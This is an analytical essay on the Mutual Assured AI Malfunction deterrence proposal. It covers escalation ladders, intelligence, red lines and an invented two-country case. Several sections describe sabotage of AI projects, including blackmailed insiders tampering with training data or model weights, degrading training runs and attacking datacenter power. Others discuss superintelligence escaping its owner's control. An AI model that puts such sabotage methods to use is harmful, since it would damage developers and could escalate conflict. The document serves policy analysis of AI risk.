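# Covert sabotage before open attack in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

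## The proposal and the deterrence ideas behind it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects that might achieve it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the name and the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper published that March in a short standard version and a longer expert one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The others are keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

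### A threat whether or not its owner keeps control

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes a dilemma for every state that does not own a superintelligence. An owner that keeps control of the system can use it against rivals, and one that loses control puts every state in danger, including itself. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before they know which will happen.

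The first half of the dilemma rests on what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it cancels nuclear deterrence. They imagine, for example, sensors that reveal hidden missile submarines, or a missile defense that stops whatever survives a first strike. The argument doesn't depend on any single weapon, because a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would produce new weapons faster than anyone could counter them.

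Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the gap between two countries matters more than which reaches superintelligence first, and that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and a disarmament attempt that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. Delaney nonetheless estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Deterrence depends on that expectation, even if it is mistaken, because a government that believes it is about to lose everything will act on that belief.

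The route that most worries the proposal's defenders is an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. It would also remove people from the process just when their oversight mattered most, so it worsens both halves of the dilemma.

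A destabilizing AI project is one that rivals believe could give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. Because the definition depends on rivals' beliefs, a company may be running such a project even if it regards its work as ordinary commerce. A maiming attack is any attack meant to disable or slow a rival's AI project, whether it corrupts a training run or destroys a building. Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses on a ladder, with espionage and covert sabotage at the bottom and strikes on datacenters near the top.

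### Denial and punishment

Deterrence makes an action less attractive by attaching an unwelcome consequence to it. The threatener needs a red line, meaning an action by the rival that is supposed to trigger a response. The rival must also believe that the threatener is able and willing to respond. Strategists distinguish two kinds of consequence, and the classic source for the distinction is *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder.

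Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail. Patrick Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a parked car: the owner fits cameras and theft-prevention devices and leaves nothing valuable inside, and the thief moves on to an easier target. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the action itself. The example in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) is the threat of economic sanctions against a state that attacks a neighbor. The sanctions do nothing to stop the tanks, but they may leave the attacker worse off even if it wins. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.)

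Adding punishment to denial reduces how reliable sabotage must be to deter a racing state. Let G be the value of success to that state, C the cost of its project, p the probability that sabotage defeats it, and S the loss from any additional punishment. The expected gain from racing is (1 − p)G − C − S. Denial raises p, and punishment raises S. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100 and C is 5. Without punishment, the expected gain stays positive until p reaches 95%. A punishment of 40 lowers that threshold to 55%. In general, the larger G is, the closer p must be to 1 for denial alone to deter racing.

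Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its program whether it halts or races and suffers a maiming attack, so it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to go ahead, because that state must spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, which leaves less for research. They add that a rival who continues despite repeated warnings has shown its intentions, so other states can justify sterner measures. Both effects are real, but neither quite meets the objection, because the first slows the racer without stopping it and the second relies on something harsher than the loss of the project.

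MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial. It crosses into deterrence by punishment at the top of its escalation ladder, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI, and MIRI expects the regime to drift in that direction. Denial is usually steadier and less escalatory than punishment, but MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay an AI project, and delay is a weak threat against a state that thinks it is racing for its survival. MIRI grants, however, that governments are often averse to risk, and a leadership facing a high chance of losing an enormous investment may hold back even where the expected gain favors going on.

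The formula gives restraint a value of zero, but a state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first will see restraint as a disaster. This is why the word "mutual" in the proposal's name matters. If sabotage holds back both sides, each loses less by showing restraint. The formula also ignores timing. If superintelligence confers a strategic monopoly, its owner may be impossible to punish, so any punishment has to come before the project succeeds.

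### What the victim knows

People often use "covert" loosely for three different situations. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has tampered with a training run, the months-long computation that produces an AI model.

Covert sabotage can go unnoticed, with engineers blaming disappointing results on a software bug or faulty chips. In other cases they find malicious code and know they were attacked, but cannot establish who did it. Sometimes investigators do trace the code to a particular government, which denies everything or declines to comment. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, so it has succeeded in this case even without an admission.

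Covert sabotage is damage done in a way that hides the attacker's identity, or the attack itself, from the victim. An attack is overt if the victim can tell it is an attack, whether or not anyone claims responsibility. Malicious code with no known sender fits both definitions, because the victim can see the attack but not who is behind it. The attacker also does not fully control whether an operation stays hidden. Sabotage designed to look like a bug can be exposed months later, and a private finding about who was responsible can leak to the press.

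Deniability, the attacker's ability to deny responsibility for an attack without being clearly refuted, also varies in degree. It is complete while the victim suspects nothing and shrinks once investigators have evidence, though a government may still benefit from refusing to confirm what everyone believes.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar dynamic for AI, in which no power dares make an outright grab for monopoly because doing so would provoke a crippling response.

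MAIM works quite differently from MAD. Under MAD, a government retaliates after it has been attacked, when retaliation no longer protects anything. Retaliation is valuable only as a threat, and a government that has to carry it out has already failed. Under MAIM, a government responds to a rival's unfinished AI project and aims to disable it before completion. A maiming attack may therefore achieve exactly what the attacker wanted, even if the threat deterred nobody.

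Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and call the nuclear parallel a teaching device. They describe MAIM as a form of preemption, closer to US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program than to MAD, which is built on retaliation. They also say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime that they can verify, whereas nuclear deterrence has lasted for generations. They conclude that MAIM therefore depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. They say critics who fault MAIM for unreliable attribution are judging it by the standards of a retaliatory system.

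They are right about denial, because corrupted code does its damage whether or not the victim knows who wrote it. But the proposal's advocates have not kept denial separate from retaliation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article published in TIME the week the proposal launched, urged the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation", and a threat of retaliation works only if the rival knows who is making it.

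Supporters of MAIM use both "preemptive" and "preventive." Strategists usually reserve "preemptive" for a strike on an enemy who is about to attack, and "preventive" for a strike on one who is growing dangerously strong. Sabotage of an unfinished AI project looks more preventive, unless one counts the bid for superintelligence as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to arguing this when they write that others could consider such a bid an act of war.

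The mutual exposure is also less even than it was between the nuclear superpowers. Delaney observes that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to attack American projects. Russia also has less AI development of its own for the Americans to damage in return.

### Prediction and recommendation

Delaney finds both a descriptive and a normative claim about MAIM in the paper. The descriptive claim is that fear of sabotage, or sabotage itself, will keep any one country from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that this condition is the safest available path and that states should work to preserve it.

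He breaks the descriptive claim into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. First, China must expect disempowerment (the 70% above). If it does, it must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, which he puts at 60%. If both happen, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war, which he also puts at 60%. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, but they show how a case can be unlikely as a whole even when each step looks plausible.

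The normative claim depends on other things, including how bad a nuclear war would be and whether a slower pace would help researchers make superintelligence safe. Some practical advice also reverses depending on whether one accepts the claim. According to Delaney, someone who favors MAIM would build datacenters in remote places and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and need not resort to missiles. Someone who would rather the United States raced ahead would harden the datacenters and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

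Hendrycks and colleagues move between the two claims. They write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI powers, and then set out measures to maintain it. In an appendix of questions and answers, they deny advocating attacks. Yet Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

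The executive summary's sentence on sabotage changed between versions. In the March 2025 version, states seeking to secure their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revision dated April 14, 2025, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new wording narrows the targets, since a project can compete without destabilizing anything. More importantly, it replaces an act with a threat. The revision is incomplete, because the April abstract still describes any aggressive bid for dominance as "met with preventive sabotage by rivals".

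A saboteur who only wants to break a project does best if the victim suspects nothing, since the victim then won't repair the damage or blame anyone. But a threat of sabotage is useless unless the other side knows about it. The first version of the sentence describes something a state could do in complete secrecy, and the second describes something it has to communicate. The proposal's escalation ladder still begins with hidden steps, even though Hendrycks and Khoja expect early escalations to serve as messages that a rival has crossed a line. This raises the question of whether a response that begins in secret can deter anyone.

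## The rungs of the ladder and the reasons for their order

Hendrycks and colleagues list five ways a state might respond to a rival's AI project: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack and broader hostilities. Each is harder to hide than the one before it, and most do more lasting damage.

### The five rungs

Intelligence agencies start with espionage to find out what a rival is training, where, and how far along the work is. Successful spies break nothing and leave no trace, but the target can't take back what they have learned. A state moves to the next rung once it decides that the project is destabilizing and knows the project's weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja expect little reluctance at this stage, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

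In covert sabotage, the attacker uses that knowledge to do damage. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with training data, chip factories or a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers can also degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The target sees a poor result and may blame its own engineers. If it finds the cause, it can undo much of the harm, since developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the tampering, as MIRI points out. They still lose the time and computing power spent since that copy was saved. An attacker moves to the next rung when the need for secrecy limits the damage too much.

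An overt cyberattack does open damage to targets such as the systems that cool a datacenter's chips and the power plants nearby. Operators know at once that they have been attacked, though they may not know by whom. They can restart equipment that survives intact, but replacing a ruined turbine or a hall of overheated chips takes much longer. The political effects are also harder to reverse than those of covert sabotage, because a government can't treat a public shutdown as a software bug.

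If cyberattacks fail, some leaders may consider a kinetic attack, which destroys a datacenter with missiles, drones or bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine these leaders arguing that it would be worse to let one country risk dominating or destroying the world. Rebuilding would be slow and any deaths would be irreversible, but a copy of the model stored elsewhere would survive.

The last rung is broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens assets unrelated to AI or moves up the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. By this point the two countries are in a general confrontation that neither can end alone.

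### Thresholds and stolen weights

The paper's diagram of the ladder divides the steps a little differently from the text. It marks three thresholds, one each for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic action. Crossing a threshold changes the kind of conflict, not just its degree. A state that corrupts a second training run after the first has not crossed a new threshold, but a state that follows the first with a blackout has crossed one that its rival can see. The diagram's "overt sabotage" is also broader than the text's "overt cyberattacks", since people can sabotage a site openly without using a computer.

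The theft of model weights shows how uncertain the boundaries between the rungs are. The diagram puts it among acts of covert sabotage, although copying a file looks like espionage and leaves the original working. One reason to count theft as a maiming attack, given in a reader's comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that it narrows the gap in capabilities that makes a project threatening. Wildeford and Delaney write that theft could let China keep up with the United States and so have less need to attack.

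Theft does not address the other half of the dilemma, however, which is the danger that the owner will lose control of the system. It creates a second owner who might lose control too. A state that fears domination may be satisfied with a stolen copy, but one that fears a runaway system has to stop the project. Theft neither disables nor slows the project, so it is more useful to think of it as an alternative to maiming.

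### Secrecy and severity

Delaney gives a longer list, drawn from the paper and his own thinking. He ranks the actions China might take against American AI by severity and expects their likelihood to fall sharply as severity rises.

| Action on Delaney's list, mildest first | Nearest of the five rungs |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on training runs and datacenters | Covert sabotage or overt cyberattack, depending on what the victim notices |
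| Unattributed physical sabotage of datacenters, cables or grid connections | Covert sabotage, but also a kinetic attack if it destroys buildings |
| Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers | None |
| Conventional missile strikes on datacenters and the power grid | Kinetic attack |
| Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Kinetic attack in its target, broader hostilities in its consequences |
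| A nuclear detonation at high altitude, which destroys electronics over a wide area | Broader hostilities |

Espionage is missing because the list covers only actions that interfere with a project. Delaney also leaves out sanctions, export controls and proxy wars, which put pressure on a country without interfering with its AI.

In the entry on unattributed sabotage, Delaney has in mind a foreign government that secretly hires local criminals, who might cut cables or even blow up a datacenter. Such an explosion would be far more destructive than a cyberattack that shut down the cooling for a day, but easier to deny than a missile. So ordering the rungs from hidden to open can give a different ladder than ordering them from mild to severe.

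A government could follow the advice to start at the bottom of the ladder by choosing either the action least likely to be traced or the one that does the least harm. Corrupting training data usually meets both criteria, but arson and assassination can be hard to trace and still do serious harm. An attacker who cares only about deniability could therefore do something that its victim would regard as an act of war if it discovered who was responsible.

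### Why the hidden steps come first

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting low on the ladder partly for diplomatic reasons. Some cyberattacks leave few visible signs of intrusion, so they can badly disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout. A government has to answer its own public when a datacenter is destroyed, but it may have no one to accuse when a model turns out worse than expected.

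Modest damage to a training run can also pass for bad luck, because runs are non-deterministic (the same code and data can give different results each time) and developers have trouble predicting how a model will turn out even when nothing has gone wrong. Larger attacks are harder to hide. Developers track a model's performance closely as it trains, and MIRI thinks they could plausibly notice interference long before training ends.

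*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that states build up their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks, so that leaders are not left choosing between a bombing raid and doing nothing. It considers kinetic strikes "likely unnecessary" if the cyber options are good enough. Hendrycks expands on this in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast episode by Kevin Frazier, Hendrycks and Jen Patja for Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security. He wants threats that are credible but as unlikely as possible to escalate. He says disabling the power plant next to a datacenter would be enough, which makes a kinetic strike "pretty needless".

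That argument holds only while the cyber options work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI may improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes steadily less feasible. States that still wanted to uphold deterrence might then consider missile strikes on the datacenter, which would risk nuclear escalation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the related problem that each attack uses up a method and the victim learns to defend against it, so usable methods could eventually run out. In both cases the lower rungs disappear while the upper ones remain, which makes the ladder more dangerous even if no one intends it.

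Trying covert sabotage first can also reduce the attacker's expected losses. Suppose that a missile strike always works, but the attacker loses 100 units through retaliation and damaged goodwill. A covert operation loses the attacker 5 units and works 30% of the time. An attacker who tries the covert operation first, and strikes only if it fails, loses an average of 5 + (0.7 × 100) = 75 units. In general, starting with the covert operation is worthwhile if the loss from it is less than its chance of success multiplied by the loss from a strike.

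Delay can reverse this result. Suppose that when the hidden operation fails, the rival might finish its superintelligence before the attacker finds out, and that the attacker's loss would then be 1,000. If the chance of this is 1%, starting with the hidden operation is still better, with an average loss of about 81. At 10%, the average loss rises to 138, and the attacker would do better to strike immediately. The break-even point is about 4%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the order of the rungs depends on having time to learn from a failure, so covert sabotage makes more sense a year before a feared breakthrough than in the last few weeks.

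### A forecast, some advice and some examples

Hendrycks and colleagues present the five rungs as a forecast of what states might do, writing that states "can" use a range of tactics and that leaders "may" consider strikes. In his conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later", once more decision-makers believe that AI is powerful, and that he was not claiming China already thought this way. Delaney is firmer about the order, and expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war.

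*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states maintain MAIM by making the escalation ladder clear to one another and improving their cyberattacks so that they can avoid kinetic ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend escalation ladders, among other measures, and argue that without such measures states would fall into unstructured preemption, in which each attacks whenever it gets nervous. The preference for cyberattacks over missiles is therefore a recommendation, while the particular tactics, such as blackmailing an insider or attacking a cooling system, are examples.

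A state does not have to climb the ladder one rung at a time. A government that discovers a rival's project very late could skip covert sabotage, and one that is content with a small delay could continue it for years.

### Disabling, warning and testing

Supporters and critics of MAIM attribute three purposes to the lower rungs. The most obvious is to disable or at least slow the targeted AI project. Secrecy helps because an undiscovered saboteur keeps access to it.

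The lower rungs are also supposed to warn the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja want each escalation to show that the attacker is willing to go further. Delaney thinks gradual escalation can reveal China's red lines even if nobody has agreed on them in advance. MIRI adds that a ladder gives the target a chance to back down. None of this can happen while the target mistakes the sabotage for an accident, and even a target that recognizes the sabotage needs some idea of what it should stop doing.

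A completely secret attack may leave the victim overconfident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that a clandestine cyberattack could lead one side to enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised. Both sides might then expect to win, whereas a warning would have made the victim more cautious.

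The third job is to test whether harsher measures are necessary. As MIRI notes, an attacker can't be confident in advance that the milder methods will work, so it has to try them to find out. The test works whether or not the victim knows about the attack, but the attacker has to be able to see the results. Training is unpredictable, so if a sabotaged model performs badly, the attacker can't be sure whether the sabotage worked or the model would have failed anyway.

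A single operation is therefore unlikely to do all three jobs of disabling, testing and warning well. If an attacker reveals an intrusion as a warning, the victim will close the gap the attacker used, and the project will be harder to disable next time. If the attacker stays silent, it keeps its access but warns nobody. The order of the rungs makes good sense for disabling and testing, but it puts the steps that give the rival the least warning first, when there is the most time to change the rival's mind.

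### A ladder both sides understand

As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals make the ladder known to each other. They recall that nuclear powers mapped the steps leading to a launch to limit misunderstandings, and they want AI powers to do the same for sabotage. Each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects should be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A state that suffers a cyberattack on a datacenter would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of a wider war.

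This allows a state to be open about its policy and secretive about each operation, much as a tax authority announces that it audits returns without saying whose. But once the ladder is well understood, its lower rungs lose some of the cover that made them attractive. If everyone knows that rivals will corrupt training runs once a project approaches an intelligence recursion, engineers will suspect sabotage in any failure at that stage, even an accidental one.

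According to Barnett and Scher, such a ladder would be more stable if there were no large jumps in severity between responses, if states communicated which violations would lead to escalation, and if both sides had clear ways to de-escalate. They also ask whether emergency communication channels would help.

The five rungs do poorly on the first of these conditions, because the step from a cyberattack to a missile strike on another country's territory is enormous. Delaney's unattributed physical sabotage would fill the gap in severity but communicate less clearly, because the victim of an unexplained explosion has to guess who caused it and what they wanted. Assassinations would fill it even less well, since they bring deliberate killing into a dispute that had been about machines. The ladder also offers very little guidance on de-escalation. A state that has suffered a blackout and wants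 to compromise needs to know what it must stop doing and how it can prove that it has stopped, possibly through inspections.

### Remote datacenters

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build large datacenters far from cities. They borrow the idea from the nuclear strategy of city avoidance, in which the superpowers placed missile silos and command posts away from major population centers so that attacking them would not automatically mean attacking a city. Delaney agrees that remote sites would reduce deaths and the risk of escalation if sabotage took place.

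The location of a datacenter's power supply matters as much as the location of the building. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that disabling a power plant is much more serious if the plant also serves a city. Building a datacenter in the desert keeps city residents away from a missile strike on it, but if it shares their grid, a cyberattack on its power supply could still affect them. Remote siting therefore protects people best when the site has its own power, and it matters on the overt cyberattack rung as well as the kinetic one.

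A remote site also puts fewer people at risk, so an attacker has less to lose by striking it. Supporters of MAIM can count this as an advantage, because a threat to destroy an isolated building is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a suburb. But the threat is also easier to carry out, and a leader who would never have approved a strike near a city might approve one in a desert. Whether remote siting makes the world safer depends on which effect is stronger. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could provide further reassurance by demonstrating that their strikes would hit only datacenters and spare population centers.

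### An invented case

In an example with two imaginary countries, a company in Velland is building the world's largest datacenter in an empty valley, with its own gas-fired power plant. The government of Orsia, a rival with nuclear weapons, is watching. The example passes through every rung of the ladder, although one or both governments could have stopped at each decision point.

1. Whether to intervene at all. In January, Orsia's spies learn that the company plans to start an intelligence recursion in December. Velland has noticed nothing. Orsia could keep watching or raise the matter privately, but its leaders fear that a complaint would expose their source. They choose covert sabotage.

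2. Whether to stay hidden. In May, the company's new model falls well short of expectations. Its engineers suspect a hardware fault, go back to a saved copy and lose seven weeks. Orsia has slowed the project, but Velland's government has received no message and the December plan stands. Orsia can now repeat the operation quietly or let Velland know that the failure was no accident. It sends an unsigned warning. The company finds the intrusion and shuts it out, but doesn't change its plan.

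3. Whether to attack openly. By September, Orsia has no hidden way back into the training system. It does have a way into the power plant, and it uses it. The datacenter goes dark for twelve days. Nobody's home loses electricity, because the plant serves only the valley, but the shutdown leads the news. Velland now has a decision of its own: it can negotiate, retaliate or harden the site. Its leaders don't want to look weak, so they refuse to talk and send soldiers to guard the valley.

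4. Whether to use force. In late November, the recursion is days away. One Orsian minister argues that another cyberattack might buy two months. A second replies that if it failed, they would find out too late. They could still accept the risk and wait, or make a final offer in which both countries halt. They decide to strike, and missiles destroy the datacenter and kill forty people.

5. Whether to widen the conflict. Orsia then discovers that the company kept a copy of the model and is preparing to run it on several smaller sites. Orsia can't find them all, so it threatens Velland's ports unless the work stops. Velland, which has just buried forty of its citizens, has already moved its own forces to a higher state of readiness. Orsia can withdraw the threat, but it can no longer decide alone whether the fighting ends.

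## Espionage and the decision to begin sabotage

Orsia's spies correctly told its leaders in January that a recursion would begin in December. A real government may lack such accurate early warning. Before starting sabotage, a government has to learn that a project exists, what it is for, how close it is to a dangerous result, and where an attacker could disrupt it.

### What satellites, intercepts and insiders can reveal

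Satellites are best at showing that a project exists. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite imagery easily exposes undeclared datacenters, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest sites give off so much heat that hiding them underground would be very difficult. Images taken over several months show how fast a site is growing and where its power and cooling come from. They reveal very little about the site's purpose, because a hall of chips looks the same from orbit whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

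Engineers write to each other about schedules, bad results and requests for more chips, so an agency that intercepts their messages can learn what they are building and how they think it is going. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that one flaw in a workplace chat program or a phone, unknown to its maker, would be enough for an agency to spy on most AI companies.

An insider can explain what a company's internal messages mean, which results mattered, and which parts of the system would be hardest to replace. But most employees at a large company know only a small part of its work, and some informants exaggerate. No source is reliable on how close the project is to its goal, because developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

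Western companies appear to be easy targets. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), calls security "shockingly lax" even at the biggest laboratories, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it is poor at most of them. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. These are judgments about how exposed the companies are, not evidence of what any intelligence service has taken.

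Arnold expects American spies to have a harder time in China. Leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and the government faces few restrictions on monitoring its citizens for signs of espionage. Chinese companies often release their models openly, which helps the Americans somewhat. Still, if Arnold is right, the United States would know less about Chinese AI development than China would know about American AI development, and would be more likely to act on a guess.

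### Arnold's observability argument

Arnold finds MAIM compelling as a way to prevent a runaway race. He objects that states can limit sabotage to dangerous projects only if they can tell them from harmless ones, and he gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

One problem is that states may watch the wrong things. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize chips, computing power and datacenters, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. Arnold's example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

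Hendrycks and colleagues cite contrary evidence from analyses that find a correlation above 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. But computing power can account for most of the differences among hundreds of models and still fail to predict the performance of the one model that most concerns a government worried about its survival.

MAIM assumes that a rival's progress will be visible for some time before it becomes decisive, but a sudden advance could shrink that period to almost nothing. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", in which an AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days, which would be too fast for any spy agency to report on in time.

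Frontier AI development is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, plus several in Europe, many with more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help once development becomes less centralized. Arnold replies that the necessary tools do not exist yet and may not until after a project has passed the critical point.

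Spying on a rival's AI project can provoke the rival. The access that lets an intelligence agency monitor a project also lets it steal its results and speed up its own country's work, and the victim may mistake the intrusion for preparation to attack. Each government therefore has reason to hide its projects, hunt for spies and spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

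Frontier models currently need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a rival will probably notice that a project exists. It is harder to judge how close the project is to becoming a threat, and the rival may know about a giant datacenter for years without knowing whether the danger is imminent.

### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

A government in that position can make two mistakes. In a false alarm, it believes a harmless project is dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is trying to build superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials order sabotage, and China retaliates. In a missed breakthrough, the government fails to recognize a dangerous project. American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence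 unopposed.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja summarize this concern as a risk that poor intelligence about a rival's progress will lead to premature maiming attacks that then escalate.

How much evidence a government should want before attacking depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the rival's project is dangerous, L the loss if the project succeeds, s the probability that sabotage stops it, and A the attacker's own loss from attacking. Attacking is worthwhile when q × s × L is greater than A, that is, when q is greater than A ÷ (s × L).

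With the invented figures from the earlier comparison and L at 1,000, the missile strike (cost 100, certain to work) is worthwhile once q passes 10%, and the covert operation (cost 5, 30% likely to work) is worthwhile once q passes about 1.7%. An attack with a lower cost can be justified on weaker evidence. Starting with covert sabotage therefore reduces the harm from each false alarm but makes false alarms more common.

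Attacks on ordinary projects could be very common. Suppose an agency watches 20 projects, one of which is preparing a recursion. It flags a dangerous project 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 ordinary ones, so a flagged project has about a 32% chance of being dangerous. That is far above both thresholds, so the arithmetic would support attacking every flagged project, even though about two-thirds of the targets would be ordinary.

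This calculation assumes the attacker knows A. If the victim of a mistaken attack discovers who did it and retaliates, A turns out to be much larger than 5, and the agency should have demanded better evidence.

Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. This can happen even if neither government has a dangerous project, because each needs only to believe that the other might suspect it of having one.

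Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the odds of conflict. They blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would frighten governments even if MAIM had never been proposed, and they argue that the proposal's communication and inspection measures would make mistakes less likely. This is a fair defense of those measures, but a less convincing defense of building a larger stock of cheap, deniable attacks, because that part of the proposal makes it easier to act on a suspicion.

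### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A clear red line would reduce both kinds of mistake, because agencies would know what to look for and developers would know what to avoid. MAIM's supporters most often suggest drawing it at the start of an intelligence recursion, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of development would fit into a year.

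In MIRI's critique of the proposal, David Abecassis sets three criteria for a red line. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and states must be able to communicate it clearly. A red line at recursion does reasonably well on communication, since most people can understand a rule against leaving AI research entirely to AIs. It does less well on the first criterion, because Hendrycks and Khoja call a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance, not the only one, so a rival might get there another way.

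Abecassis sees the most trouble in monitoring. AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, so a developer can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem. A developer can also get closer to automated research without aiming for it. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at building AI, and its developer can improve it a good deal after training by giving it new tools or further instruction.

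Abecassis also worries that the line comes too late. A company could be using AI for ordinary software development one week and for a recursion the next, with the same model on the same chips. He notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for anyone to identify and respond to it. He gives no timescale, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks.

Proponents reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But a rival can use only the time left after it notices the recursion. Suppose an agency needs two months to detect a recursion, brief its leaders and begin an operation. If the recursion takes a year, ten months remain, but if it takes six weeks, the operation begins too late. Even in the slower case, a tenfold speedup would give the project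 about twenty months' worth of ordinary progress before the operation began. The agency would also have to choose its response without knowing how long the recursion would take.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by shutting down the US power grid. Laws also work despite vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations. They suggest that states could begin with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks about how they would respond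 to particular developments.

The power grid example supports the proposal less than intended. Nobody knows exactly how large a blackout would bring nuclear retaliation, but everybody can see a blackout. With a recursion, a government may be unsure both where its rival has drawn the line and whether its own companies have crossed it. The legal comparison is also limited, because a court eventually decides what was reasonable, whereas no court would rule on whether a training project deserved sabotage. Talks between states would help clarify where the line is, but establishing whether a company has crossed it requires evidence from inside the laboratories.

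### How automated AI research was in late 2026

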